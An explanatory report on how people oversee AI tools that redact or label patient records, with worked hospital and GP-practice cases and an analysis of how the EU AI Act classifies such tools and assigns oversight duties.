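# Human oversight of AI tools that redact or label patient data

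## What the tools do and where a person can intervene

Human oversight of AI tools that redact or label patient data covers the ways people check, correct, limit or stop those tools. Hospitals, general practices and research bodies hold a lot of free text about patients, from clinic letters to scanned referral notes. Researchers want it for studies, and patients read it on their phones. Before either group sees the text, somebody has to remove or hide what that group should not see, which is slow by hand. Dorémus, Russon and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Moderate-Sized Language Models for Reliable Patient Data Deidentification*, needed emergency notes for a trauma observatory and ruled out manual deidentification because of the staff and time it would take.

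Researchers have studied automated redaction for two decades, but everyday use is still patchy. Chen (2025), in *AI-Driven Document Redaction in UK Public Authorities*, sent freedom-of-information requests to 44 authorities in healthcare, government and higher education, and found only one actively using AI for redaction.

### One letter, from scan to release

Suppose a hospital wants to pass a letter from its rheumatology clinic to researchers. If the letter exists only as a scan, software must first turn the image into text (optical character recognition, or OCR), which can introduce errors. In *Not What the Doctor Ordered*, Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues (2025) used 204 referral letters, some typed, some scanned and some handwritten. They put fictitious names into the text and swapped characters in some of them to imitate OCR errors. A surname with two wrong letters may match nothing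 on a list of names, but a human reader will often recognise it at once.

To redact text, the tool then marks a span, or stretch of text, wherever it finds an identifier. An identifier is any detail that can point to a patient, either directly (a name) or in combination with others (a rare job and a village). To label text, the tool attaches a category, such as a diagnosis code or "do not show to patient", to a passage or the whole record.

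The next step is masking or replacement. Redaction means removing or masking identifiers or other protected passages, for instance with a black bar. Some organisations put realistic substitutes in their place. Posada, Datta and colleagues (2026), in *SHIELD*, did this with clinical notes from Stanford. They swapped names for plausible other names, encrypted record numbers into numbers of the same length, and moved all of a patient's dates by the same interval of 3 to 90 days, so that the time between a scan and an operation stays true. Substitutes also hide any real name the tool missed, because a reader cannot tell it from the invented ones. They hide it from the person checking too, who should therefore see the original text with the tool's marks on it as well as the finished version.

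De-identification is the general term for this work, whatever the legal status of the result. Pseudonymised data can be linked to a person only by using separately kept information, such as an encryption key or a table matching old and new record numbers. Data are anonymous if nobody can identify a person from them by any means reasonably likely to be used. Destroying the key does not by itself make the data anonymous, because the text may still describe the only vet in a named village.

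A human reviewer now checks whether the tool treated the letter correctly, and someone makes the release decision, which is whether to disclose, withhold, share or reuse the data. In a small organisation, one person may do both. The release decision also depends on who will receive the data and on what terms, so the hospital should sometimes withhold even a perfectly redacted letter.

### Rules, trained recognisers and language models

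Rules and dictionaries are the oldest kind of tool. A rule describes a pattern, such as the digits and slashes of a date, and a dictionary lists names, places or terms. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Prevalence of Sensitive Terms in Clinical Notes Using Natural Language Processing Techniques*, drew up 781 sensitive terms and searched a year of children's and young people's notes for exact matches. Anyone can read such a list and see why the tool flagged a note. But Kuo, Soltan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification*, point out that local dictionaries are vulnerable to spelling errors and need redoing for each new dataset. Local dictionaries also cause over-redaction, the removal of text that should have stayed. For example, a surname list that includes Colles will remove the name from "Colles' fracture", a common wrist break.

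A trained recogniser learns from notes in which people have already marked the identifiers. It then uses the surrounding words to estimate whether each word in a new note is part of a name, date or other identifier. Labelling can work in a similar way. In *A Natural Language Processing Model to Identify Confidential Content*, Rabbani, Bedgood and colleagues (2023) split adolescents' notes into pieces of about ten words. One statistical model used the words in each piece to estimate the probability that it held something confidential, and a second model turned the spread of those probabilities into a score for the whole note. Notes scoring 0.5 or more became candidates for human review, with the riskiest sentences highlighted.

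Recognisers of this kind depend heavily on the notes used to train them. Kuo and colleagues tested one, AnonCAT, on records from a UK hospital group, and it missed most of the phone numbers because internal extensions and bleep numbers had an unfamiliar format. (A miss is an identifier or protected passage that the tool or the reviewer leaves in place.) Retraining on local examples fixed the problem with phone numbers, but the retrained version missed more names than before.

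A large language model (LLM), the technology behind chatbots, works from written instructions, usually with a few examples, and an engineer can use it in two ways. Burkin (2026), in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, has the model read a note in pieces of 2,000 characters and return only a list of the identifiers in it. Ordinary software then finds each listed item in the note and masks it, leaving the rest of the text unchanged. If the model lists something that is not in the note, the software drops it.

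The alternative is to have the model rewrite the whole note without the identifiers. The model then generates every word of the output, and any word can be wrong. Kuo and colleagues found that one small model, Gemma-7b, added a past injury to a patient's history, offered treatment recommendations and translated text into other languages. They saw no such changes in the GPT-4 outputs they read. Both models are now old, so these findings illustrate a type of error but don't show how often current models make it.

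When a tool only marks spans, a reviewer looks for misses and over-redaction, both of which are visible in the original. When a tool rewrites the text, the reviewer must also check that the remaining words are still the clinician's own. An invented injury reads as smoothly as a real one, so this check requires comparing the output with the original. Software can do this word by word, since the two texts should be identical outside the masked places.

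A summary score is a weaker test because it can miss small but serious errors. Kuo and colleagues used the Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into another. Gemma-7b's failure was easy to spot, with more than 700 edits per record compared with 67 for redaction by clinicians. But changing a "left" knee to a "right" one adds only four edits.

Labels that come with quotations need a similar comparison. Rabbani, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of a Large Language Model to Identify Confidential Content*, asked GPT-3.5 whether adolescents' notes held confidential content and had it quote the passages. Only 40 of the 306 quotations they checked came accurately from the notes. GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, but with any model, a reviewer who reads the quotations instead of the note risks relying on inaccurate ones, unless software first confirms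 that they appear in it.

### Case A: 100,000 clinic letters for a research dataset

In case A, a hospital redacts 100,000 clinic letters and gives the redacted letters to researchers. The hospital releases them all at once or in a few large batches, and it can take its time beforehand.

A missed identifier harms whoever it exposes, who may be the patient, a relative or a member of staff named in the letter. In the radiology and pathology reports that Kuo and colleagues studied, 6,870 of 6,901 names belonged to health professionals. Patients' names presumably make up a larger share in clinic letters, because each letter is about one patient and is often addressed to them.

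The hospital can repair a miss if researchers work inside a secure data environment, where it controls access and nobody takes copies away. It can then withdraw the letter and correct it. Kuo and colleagues recommend such environments because redaction is imperfect. Once copies are in circulation, the hospital cannot get them back, and further uses can spread the missed information. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) examined text that a language model had reproduced from unredacted patient records. It found 30 identifiers that an automated detection tool had overlooked, along with 98 other sensitive details outside the standard definition. A redacted dataset would contain far fewer such details, but a model trained on it could still reproduce a missed name.

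Over-redaction in case A harms the researchers and, through them, the patients their research should help. If the hospital has kept the originals, it can reverse the error by running a better tool over them. But someone has to notice the error first, and if the tool removes a diagnosis without leaving a placeholder, a reader can't tell from the redacted record that one was ever made.

### Case B: sensitivity labels on a record that patients read online

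In case B, a tool labels entries in a general practice record as sensitive before the patient sees them online. The details here come from England. In NHS England's *Redacting information for online record access*, redaction has a narrower meaning than in case A. The practice hides an entry from the online view, but clinicians can still see it. Staff can hide only an entire entry, not a word or a sentence within it. Existing screening software produces a shortlist, and a person must decide on each item. Release is ongoing, because each new letter or test result may become visible as soon as somebody files it.

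The entries that need redacting include information about third parties (anyone other than the patient and the clinician) and information likely to cause serious harm. NHS England gives the example of a safeguarding letter about children at risk that sits in the perpetrator's own record. Another example is a neighbour's report that a family member may be abusing an elderly patient. If the tool misses such an entry, the child or the neighbour can be harmed, and sometimes the patient can be too. NHS Digital's *Safeguarding patients from harm or distress* mentions patients under coercion, who cannot keep their record secure from somebody else. Hiding the entry even a minute later prevents further reading, but cannot undo what someone has already read.

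An unnecessary flag hides part of a patient's record from them. It hides the whole entry, so one remark about a sister can also hide the rest of the consultation. The flag is technically easy to remove, and patients can ask for this, according to NHS Digital's *Supporting victims and survivors of domestic or sexual abuse*, but the online system does not tell them that anything is missing. When someone formally requests a copy of the record, however, the practice should tell them about the redaction and give the reason, according to NHS England's *Subject access requests*. Flagging generously is therefore not a safe default in case B. It can also be unlawful, because a practice is not allowed to hide an entry to conceal an error or spare a doctor criticism.

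When a patient changes practice, the electronic transfer removes even correct redactions, so the new practice has to check the record again.

### Provider, deployer and controller

The law assigns duties by role. Under the EU AI Act, the provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation using the system under its own authority. Data protection law adds the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data.

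In case A, the hospital is the controller and deployer, and the software company is the provider. A hospital that builds its own tool and puts it into service under its own name is also the provider. In case B, the practice is the controller. Ali (2026) explains in *Data sovereignty and stewardship* that each English practice holds this role for its registered patients, although a proposal would shift some of that control. The AI Act does not govern a practice in Leeds that uses such a tool on its own patients. A practice in Dublin using the same software would be a deployer, and the extent of its obligations under the Act would depend on whether the tool was classed as high-risk.

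### Four places for oversight

People can exercise oversight at four places in these processes, and each leaves something uncovered.

| Where people act | Case A | Case B | What can escape them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each output | A reviewer reads every letter before it joins the dataset | A trained member of staff accepts or rejects every proposed flag | In case B, entries that the tool never flagged |
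| Review of a sample | A reviewer compares some hundreds of random letters with the originals | The practice rereads a random set of entries, flagged and unflagged | Rare errors that the sample happens not to contain |
| Monitoring with power to stop | A data manager watches failures and masking rates for each clinic and can halt the run | A named lead watches flag rates and complaints and can switch the tool off | The single bad letter or entry |
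| Design or approval of the whole process | The hospital settles what counts as an identifier, which tool to use and who may receive the data | The practice settles the code lists, who decides and when access opens | Later changes, such as a new letter template |

How much human oversight an organisation needs depends on the harm the tool could do. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors data protection in the EU's own institutions, has a checklist on human intervention in automated decisions. It calls for more formal and fail-safe oversight where processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk, and accepts lighter arrangements elsewhere (EDPS, 2026).

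Having a person approve each output seems the strictest option, and in case A its feasibility depends mostly on labour. Posada and colleagues did this for 1,394 notes. An LLM first marked the identifiers, two trained people reviewed each note, and a senior annotator settled their disagreements. At two minutes a letter, one person would need about 3,300 hours, or about two working years, to read 100,000 letters once.

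In case B, approval is practical, but it is a weaker check than it sounds. Staff can reject needless flags on the shortlist, but a safeguarding letter that the tool missed will not be there. They will find it only by reading the documents the tool did not flag.

A model checking its own output is no substitute for a person at any of the four places where one can intervene. When Burkin had an LLM verify the identifiers it had found, the model rejected about a quarter of the true ones.

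Overseeing a system is a different job from checking single outputs, because some faults become visible only across many records. In a pilot by Rabbani, Bedgood and colleagues, the tool flagged 60 of one clinic's 264 notes, and 29 of those came from a single clinician. Reviewers read that clinician's 20 riskiest notes and found an automatic phrase that copied the patient's tobacco history into note after note. Correcting the notes one at a time would have left the phrase in place to affect new notes. Chen cites research in which name-detection tools made more errors on names associated with Black and Asian or Pacific Islander people. A reviewer who corrects one missed name has done the immediate job properly, but someone has to count misses by group to see the pattern.

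The person who sees a pattern must also be able to act on it. The EDPS checklist, as the law firm DLA Piper summarises it, includes whether operators have authority to override, suspend or disregard automated outputs. Software can do some of the stopping automatically. Burkin's pipeline returns nothing if one of its detectors fails, so that nobody mistakes a partly cleaned note for a clean one. Somebody still has to find out why it stopped and decide what happens to the letters already processed.

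People make other choices before the tool produces any output. Burkin's toolkit has one setting that favours recall, the share of true identifiers that the tool finds, and another that favours precision, the share of flagged items that are true identifiers. A hospital that lets copies leave the building has good reason to favour recall, even though more text will be lost, while one that keeps its data in a secure environment might reasonably favour precision. This choice belongs in a written policy, because a reviewer checking a single letter cannot make it. Half of the authorities that Chen approached replied that they had no formal policy on redaction.

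## Which tools the AI Act treats as high-risk

The AI Act's main duties on human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) apply only to high-risk systems, so a hospital that buys a redaction or labelling tool has to find out whether the tool is high-risk. Most tools that only remove identifiers are not. Labelling tools are harder to classify because their status depends heavily on how the labels are used. For example, the same diagnosis code can be routine paperwork on an invoice and part of a medical device in a heart clinic.

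Article 6 of the Act sets the test for whether an AI system is high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) is the main guide to that test. It came out on 19 May, more than three months after the legal deadline. Consultation closed on 23 July, according to the law firm Arendt. A week later another firm, Mayer Brown (2026), still listed it as a draft, and no final version seems to have appeared since. Any paragraph cited from the draft is therefore worth checking against the latest version. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

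### The two routes in Article 6

Only an AI system can be high-risk under the Act. The Act defines an AI system, roughly, as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce an output. Trained recognisers and language models fit this definition. An exact search for a fixed list of words, such as the one Lee and colleagues used, probably does not, because people wrote every rule it applies.

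Under the first route, in Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk only if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I. These include the laws on medical devices and laboratory tests. The law must also require a third-party conformity assessment, in which an independent body checks the product before it goes on sale.

A safety component is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or would endanger them if it failed. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, clarified this part of the Act in July 2026. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the new wording. Systems used only for purposes such as service efficiency, automation or quality control do not count as safety components unless their failure would endanger health or safety.

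The second route, in Article 6(2), concerns uses. Annex III lists them in eight areas, such as biometrics, employment and law enforcement. The list is closed, so a use that is missing from it is not high-risk by this route, however harmful the errors may be. Healthcare is not one of the eight areas. It appears in three entries under essential services:

- Point 5(a) covers systems with which public authorities, or others on their behalf, evaluate whether a person is eligible for essential benefits and services, including healthcare, or grant, reduce or withdraw them.
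- Point 5(c) covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance.
- Point 5(d) covers the classification of emergency calls, the dispatch of emergency services and the triage of emergency patients.

Point 5(a) covers earlier steps as well as the final decision. The European Commission includes a system that assesses applications for healthcare to determine whether an outside body should examine them in depth, even if a case handler decides whether to forward each one. It also includes a system that checks people's eligibility for breast screening while drawing up invitations. A system that only identifies people who need preventive care is not covered, as long as nobody uses its output to prioritise or exclude them.

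On either route, classification starts from the provider's intended use, as described in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. If a company markets a text-labelling tool as suitable for almost anything, the European Commission will take its purpose to include the high-risk uses. Ruling out emergency care in the terms of service makes no difference if the brochure shows the tool being used in an emergency department.

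### Exemptions for minor tasks

Some systems match an entry in Annex III but do only a small job within it. Article 6(3) lets the provider exempt such a system if it does any one of four things:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review.
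- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

The European Commission reads all four exemptions narrowly, because an exempt system must not materially influence the outcome of a decision. None of the exemptions applies to systems that are high-risk under the product route.

For tools that handle records, the procedural and preparatory exemptions matter most. The draft illustrates the procedural exemption with software for visa files. The software may turn scans into text, sort items into fixed folders such as "identity documents", and mark exact duplicates. It loses the exemption if it hides or filters out documents, ranks them by merit, or labels some as "less useful". By the same reasoning, filing letters by clinic is a procedural task, but choosing which letters a decision-maker will see is not.

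A preparatory task comes before the assessment and supplies only general input, for instance by indexing or linking documents. A task is no longer preparatory if the system recommends an outcome or evaluates the case. The European Commission exempts a tool that summarises medical reports for a case handler who grants or refuses healthcare benefits, because the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports. This exemption seems generous, since a summary that leaves out a diagnosis can decide a claim if the case handler does not open the reports.

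A provider cannot use any of the exemptions if its system profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, behaviour or reliability. Simply sorting people by age or sex is not necessarily profiling. A tool that finds "type 2 diabetes" in a doctor's letter and attaches the matching code probably does not profile the patient, because it only restates what the doctor wrote. A tool that infers undiagnosed diabetes from prescriptions and blood results predicts something about the patient's health, which is much closer to profiling.

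The provider decides for itself whether an exemption applies, but Article 6(4) requires it to document the assessment and register the system in an EU database before the system goes on sale or into service. According to the European Commission, the document should describe the intended purpose, explain why the system matches Annex III, name the exemption and the reasons for it, and explain why there is no profiling. Market surveillance authorities can ask for the document at any time, order corrections, and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

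Hospitals can check the database before they buy, but a provider that believes its tool matches no entry in Annex III would see no need to register it. If a redaction tool is missing from the database, the provider may have decided that no entry applies, or it may never have checked. The hospital should therefore get the provider's reasoning in writing.

### Human review and linked systems

A supplier cannot take a tool out of the high-risk class by putting a person in charge of the final decision. The European Commission explains in paragraph 70 of the draft that human involvement does not change what the system is for. The Act requires oversight because a tool is high-risk, so providing oversight cannot also exempt the tool from that class. At most, human involvement can help to show that a task is procedural or preparatory, as with the summaries of medical reports.

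Splitting a system into harmless-looking parts does not avoid the high-risk classification either. Suppose one module redacts referral letters, a second extracts diagnoses, and a third ranks people for a limited number of home-care hours. The draft gives ranking people for home care as an example of a high-risk use. If the modules' joint output materially influences who gets care, the European Commission treats them as one high-risk system, and the extraction module cannot be exempted separately. The same applies to AI agents that pass work to one another.

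The redaction module can stay outside the high-risk category only if it is separable and does not feed the ranking. If the ranking module uses the redacted letters, over-redaction could affect the ranking, for instance by removing the diagnosis that explains why a patient needs help at home.

### Court documents compared with health records

The Act comes closest to classifying redaction tools in a sentence about courts. Point 8(a) of Annex III covers AI that helps judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. Recital 61, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, excludes "purely ancillary administrative activities", such as anonymising or pseudonymising judicial decisions, documents or data. The European Commission explains in paragraph 419 that this work is not linked directly enough to judicial reasoning to "assist" the judge in the relevant sense.

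The AI Act has no such sentence for health records. The same reasoning applies well to the research letters in case A, since nobody will use the redacted copies to decide a patient's care. But the hospital hardly needs that reasoning, because Recital 61 limits a broad Annex III entry about assisting judges, and Annex III has no matching entry about assisting doctors to limit.

The comparison with anonymising court judgments does not hold for the sensitivity labels in case B. Hiding an entry changes what a particular patient can learn and may protect a particular child, whereas anonymising a judgment does not change the outcome for the parties. The comparison also fails when an official will use a redacted record to decide that patient's claim for benefits. Both tasks may still be called "redaction", but they affect an individual case and the court examples do not.

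The Commission could add Case B to the list later. Article 7 allows it to add uses within the eight existing areas if they carry a risk at least as great as that of the uses already listed. It has to consider whether the people affected are in a vulnerable position and how easily someone can reverse the outcome. Both factors would weigh heavily if a safeguarding letter were shown to an abuser.

### Five tools classified

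Each tool below is an AI system in use in the EU, outside the exclusions for research.

| Tool | Product route (Annex I) | Listed use (Annex III) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: redaction of letters for research | No medical purpose | No matching entry | Not high-risk |
| Case B: sensitivity labels on records that patients read online | Not normally part of a medical device | No entry fits well | Probably not high-risk |
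| Diagnosis codes for billing | No medical purpose or safety function | Claims handling is outside point 5(c) | Not high-risk |
| Label that ranks emergency patients | Applies if the tool is a device that needs third-party assessment | Otherwise point 5(d) | High-risk |
| Label that feeds a diagnosis | Usually a device that needs third-party assessment | No entry for diagnosis | Usually high-risk |

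In Case A, the tool is intended to produce text for researchers. It does not diagnose or treat anyone, so it is not a medical device, and Annex III does not list preparing research data. The tool is therefore not high-risk, and the provider needs no exemption and has nothing to register. This is true whether the hospital checks every letter or none, so any duty to check them must come from other law, chiefly data protection law.

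In **Case B**, a general practice in Dublin, there are two arguments that the tool is high-risk. The first is that it is a safety component, because a label that keeps a safeguarding letter away from an abuser is meant to prevent harm. However, a safety component has to belong to a product covered by one of the Annex I laws, and a website where patients read their records is not normally such a product. The argument becomes serious if the supplier builds the labels into record software that is itself a medical device and needs third-party assessment.

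The second argument is that online access forms part of a healthcare service, so hiding an entry "reduces" that service under point 5(a). This reading seems strained because the draft's examples concern people who seek care or benefits, while this tool assesses entries in a record rather than anyone's entitlement. If an authority accepted the argument, the exemptions would be unlikely to help, because proposing which documents to hide is the kind of judgement that the visa example excludes from them. Having a member of staff approve every flag would not help either.

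Some tools read a discharge letter and assign diagnosis codes, which the hospital sends to an insurer for payment. The European Commission gives billing controls as an example of a function with no safety role. It also places the handling of health-insurance claims outside point 5(c), even though the outcome may affect what an insured person receives. Claims by companies for their costs are also outside point 5(a).

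A system can be high-risk if the payer uses it to evaluate the patient. A system that checks people's own applications for sickness benefit and flags suspicious ones is high-risk under point 5(a). If the provider of a coding tool intends its codes to be used by a system that sets individual premiums, point 5(c) applies to the two systems together.

A tool that reads the intake nurse's note and marks each emergency patient red, amber or green is high-risk, whether or not it makes a clinical assessment. Point 5(d) is clumsily worded and, read literally, concerns the "dispatching" of triage systems. But the European Commission's example of a high-risk system is AI that prioritises patients in an emergency department, even without assessing them clinically. If the tool does make a clinical assessment, it may be a medical device, and it then takes the product route if device law requires third-party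 assessment.

The draft also treats a system as high-risk if it alerts staff to a life-threatening call waiting in the queue, even though a person decides what to do about it. It excludes software that transcribes a call and picks out keywords. A label that records "chest pain" because the caller used those words might therefore not be high-risk, but one that reads "life-threatening" would be.

A tool that reads clinic letters and attaches the label "possible heart failure" for a cardiologist to act on is high-risk under the AI Act. Annex III has no entry for diagnosis, so the tool qualifies through the product route, which covers medical devices that need an independent assessment. Under Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Devices Regulation, software that supplies information for diagnostic or treatment decisions belongs in risk class IIa or higher, and manufacturers of devices in those classes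 generally need such an assessment. The AI Act's exemptions for minor tasks do not apply.

If the label only helps staff find old letters, the tool probably has no medical purpose and is not a medical device. A tool that feeds labels to a separate diagnostic program is a safety component, whatever its supplier calls it, if it forms part of that program and a wrong label would endanger patients.

The July amendment may reduce the duties for devices without changing their class. Under the new Article 2(13), the Commission can limit certain requirements, including human oversight, where product law already gives equal or better protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and requirements this applies to.

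### Research and testing

Article 2(6) excludes from the Act any AI system developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A university group that writes a recogniser to prepare one trauma dataset, and uses it for nothing else, has a good claim to this exclusion. A company that sells the same redaction product to researchers and to hospital records departments does not, because the product also serves other purposes. The exclusion makes little difference to redaction tools, which would not be high-risk anyway. It matters more for an experimental labelling tool that ranks patients or suggests diagnoses.

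Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act before a system goes on the market or into service, but it does not exclude testing in real-world conditions. A team can run a new triage label over last year's records under this exclusion. If the team tries the label for a month in a working emergency department, it needs to check the Act's rules on real-world testing. Data protection law applies to the records in both cases.

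### When a hospital changes the purpose

Under Article 25, a deployer that makes a system high-risk by changing its intended purpose takes on the provider's obligations, even if it did not build the system. For example, a hospital buys a tool that codes diagnoses for billing, and its emergency department starts using the codes to decide which patients to see first. The supplier never intended this use, so the hospital has to meet the provider's obligations for a triage system.

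A hospital that uses a general-purpose chatbot for triage changes the chatbot's purpose if the supplier has clearly and consistently excluded that use. If the supplier promoted the chatbot for every kind of hospital work, triage was arguably part of its purpose from the start, and the supplier should have treated the chatbot as high-risk.

A deployer also becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one. Both rules apply only if the system is already high-risk, so a hospital can retrain a redaction tool on its own letters, as Kuo and colleagues did with AnonCAT, without taking on a provider's obligations. Retraining a tool that assigns triage labels can make the hospital a provider, because retraining counts as a substantial modification if the original conformity assessment did not foresee the change and the change affects compliance with the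 high-risk requirements. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which contains these rules.

A tool's purpose can also change gradually, without anyone deciding to change it. For example, the codes might appear on a shared screen, where ward staff find them useful and within a few months are ranking patients by them. A hospital can guard against this by writing down what each label is for and naming someone who must approve any new use.

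### When the rules apply

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the requirements for the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for products under Annex I from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. This was partly because the technical standards that providers need were late. Only one of those standards, on quality management, had come out by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service keeps up to date.

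The compliance date for a tool that labels emergency patients by priority therefore depends on why the Act treats it as high-risk. If the tool is a medical device that needs third-party assessment, its provider has eight months longer to comply than if the tool matched only point 5(d).

Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin to apply come under them only if their design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. The *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, updated after the July amendment, still lists the 2030 date.

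The Act does not define "public authority". The European Commission draws on the Court of Justice's case law to include bodies that the state set up under public law and bodies that provide public services with special legal powers. Many public hospitals would qualify. If one installs a triage tool in early 2027, it may have until August 2030 to comply. A similar tool sold only to private clinics could stay in use without ever meeting the requirements, as long as nobody significantly changes its design.

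## What the AI Act requires of providers and deployers

Articles 14, 26 and 27 of the AI Act apply only to providers and deployers of high-risk systems, such as a tool that assigns emergency triage labels or a redaction module that feeds a ranking for home care. They do not apply to case A, and probably not to case B.

Other organisations can adopt the same rules voluntarily, and Article 95 encourages codes of conduct for this. The hospital in case A could write the provider's duties into its purchase contract and enforce them itself, though no AI regulator would. A practice in Leeds, which is outside the Act, could do the same.

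### AI literacy

Article 4 applies to every AI system, high-risk or not. It concerns AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge people need to use AI in an informed way and to recognise its risks. Until July 2026, providers and deployers had to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff. Under the amended text, which Osborne Clarke reproduces, they must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" but need not guarantee any specific level in any individual. Lawmakers made the change because the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened small ones in particular, according to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

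The measures must still take account of what staff already know, where they use the tool and which people it affects. An hour of training on twenty of the hospital's own letters, some still containing details the tool missed, would be easier to defend than a general video about chatbots. The wording is stricter for high-risk tools, because Article 26 requires the people who oversee them to be competent.

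### Five abilities

Under Article 14(1), the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. The aim, in Article 14(2), is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. Article 14(4) then lists five things that an overseer, the person to whom the deployer assigns oversight, must be able to do. The Act leaves the means open. These features would be reasonable ones:

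| The overseer must be able to | Redaction tool | Labelling tool |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and monitor it | The manual gives recall for each type of identifier and letter, and a screen tracks masking rates by clinic | The manual describes the patients in the tests, and a screen compares today's mix of colours with the usual one |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Managers mix letters with known misses into the queue and tell reviewers which ones they overlooked | The nurse enters a colour before seeing the tool's |
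| Interpret the output | Each mask shows its category beside the original text, so "Parkinson" appears as a supposed surname | The screen defines each colour and highlights the words in the note that led to it |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | The reviewer can restore a word, mask another or send the letter for manual redaction | The nurse can change the colour in one step |
| Intervene in the system or stop it | A pause button holds back unfinished letters | A switch clears the tool's colours and returns the department to manual triage |

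A provider can formally meet each of these requirements and still leave the overseer unable to oversee the tool effectively. Suppose the redaction manual states a recall of 99%, and everyone in the records office signs to confirm they have read it. If the provider measured that figure on typed letters but the hospital mostly sends handwritten scans, the staff still do not understand the tool's limits. An average also hides local faults, such as AnonCAT's failure to redact internal phone extensions.

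To address automation bias, a provider might put a permanent banner on the screen warning that AI can make mistakes. This arguably satisfies the Act's wording, which only requires that people remain aware of their tendency to over-rely on the output, but staff stop noticing banners. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) offers a similar sample checklist item, on whether the overseer knows about the tendency to overtrust AI, which an auditor could tick based on one training slide.

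Numbers can hinder interpretation as easily as they help it. If the triage screen shows "amber, 0.87", a nurse may read this as an 87% chance that the patient is urgent, when it may only be the model's score for the colour it ranked highest, which nobody has checked against real patients' outcomes.

An override can come too late. For example, a reviewer might restore a diagnosis that the redaction module wrongly removed, but if the home-care ranking ran an hour earlier on the faulty version and nothing triggers a rerun, the patient stays at the bottom of the list. Overrides also fail when they take more effort than agreement, for instance if a nurse needs a consultant's signature to change a colour but not to accept one.

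The stop function must bring the system to a halt "in a safe state", and someone has to define that state in advance. If the triage tool stops and its last colours stay on the wall screen, staff will keep using them as if they were current. The labelling tool in Case B has no wholly safe state. If it stops, the practice either lets new entries appear unchecked or holds them all back until a person has read them, which delays patients' access. Holding them back for a day or two usually does less harm.

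### What the provider builds and what it leaves to the hospital

Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures that are appropriate for the deployer to carry out, or do both. In either case, the provider must identify the measures before the system goes on the market or into service, so a contract clause that says "the customer is responsible for human review" is not enough.

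Suppose a tool redacts 2,000 letters a day and its instructions tell the hospital to have a person verify every one. At two minutes each, that is about 67 hours of reading a day. A records office with two clerks cannot do this, so the provider needs to find another measure or sell to a different customer. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 into questions for job-selection tools. Several also suit a hospital's buying team, such as whether the measures left to the deployer are feasible, and whether the provider and deployer have a continuing way to refine the measures as new risks emerge.

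The division of duties between provider and deployer is poorly suited to automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) compares this division with psychological research, which traces the bias to system design but also to motivation, organisation and working conditions. Although the provider controls the screen, the hospital decides how many patients one nurse must triage in an hour. Yet the only provision that names automation bias is addressed to the provider. Any duty on the hospital to counter the bias has to come from its general duty to give overseers the necessary support.

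The two sides meet in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires these to be concise, complete, correct and clear, and a hospital can use the required contents as a list of things to ask for:

- the intended purpose, and the known circumstances in which the tool could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights;
- the accuracy that the provider tested and that the hospital can expect, with the metrics used and anything known to lower it;
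- where appropriate, performance for particular groups of patients and specifications for the input, such as scan quality;
- help with interpreting the output;
- the oversight measures, including the technical ones;
- changes the provider has already planned, and the maintenance and updates the tool needs;
- where relevant, how to collect, store and read the logs.

The phrase "where appropriate" gives the provider some discretion to leave out results for separate groups. A hospital should ask for them anyway, because there is evidence that name-detection tools make more errors on some ethnic groups' names than on others'.

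### What the hospital must do

Article 26 requires the hospital to use a high-risk system according to its instructions and to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". For the triage label, competence means that these people can triage patients without it. Authority means that the nurse on the night shift can change a triage colour and that someone on the same shift can switch the tool off. Support includes time, cover for breaks and a person to ask. The hospital may decide how to organise this oversight.

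If the hospital controls the system's input, it must make sure that input is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. For a tool that reads intake notes, this could mean stopping a ward from pasting in last year's note.

The hospital must also monitor the system as the instructions describe. If it has reason to consider that the tool may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. This threshold is low. For example, a charge nurse might notice that the tool has marked three elderly patients green because their notes read "off legs", a common phrase for a sudden loss of mobility that can signal serious illness. The hospital would have enough reason to suspend use and investigate, even if nobody had been harmed and the nurse could not prove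 a pattern. Serious incidents require separate and faster reporting. The hospital must also keep any logs it controls for at least six months.

Before using a high-risk tool that should be listed in the EU database, a public hospital must also check that it is. If the tool is not listed, the hospital may not use it and must tell the provider or distributor.

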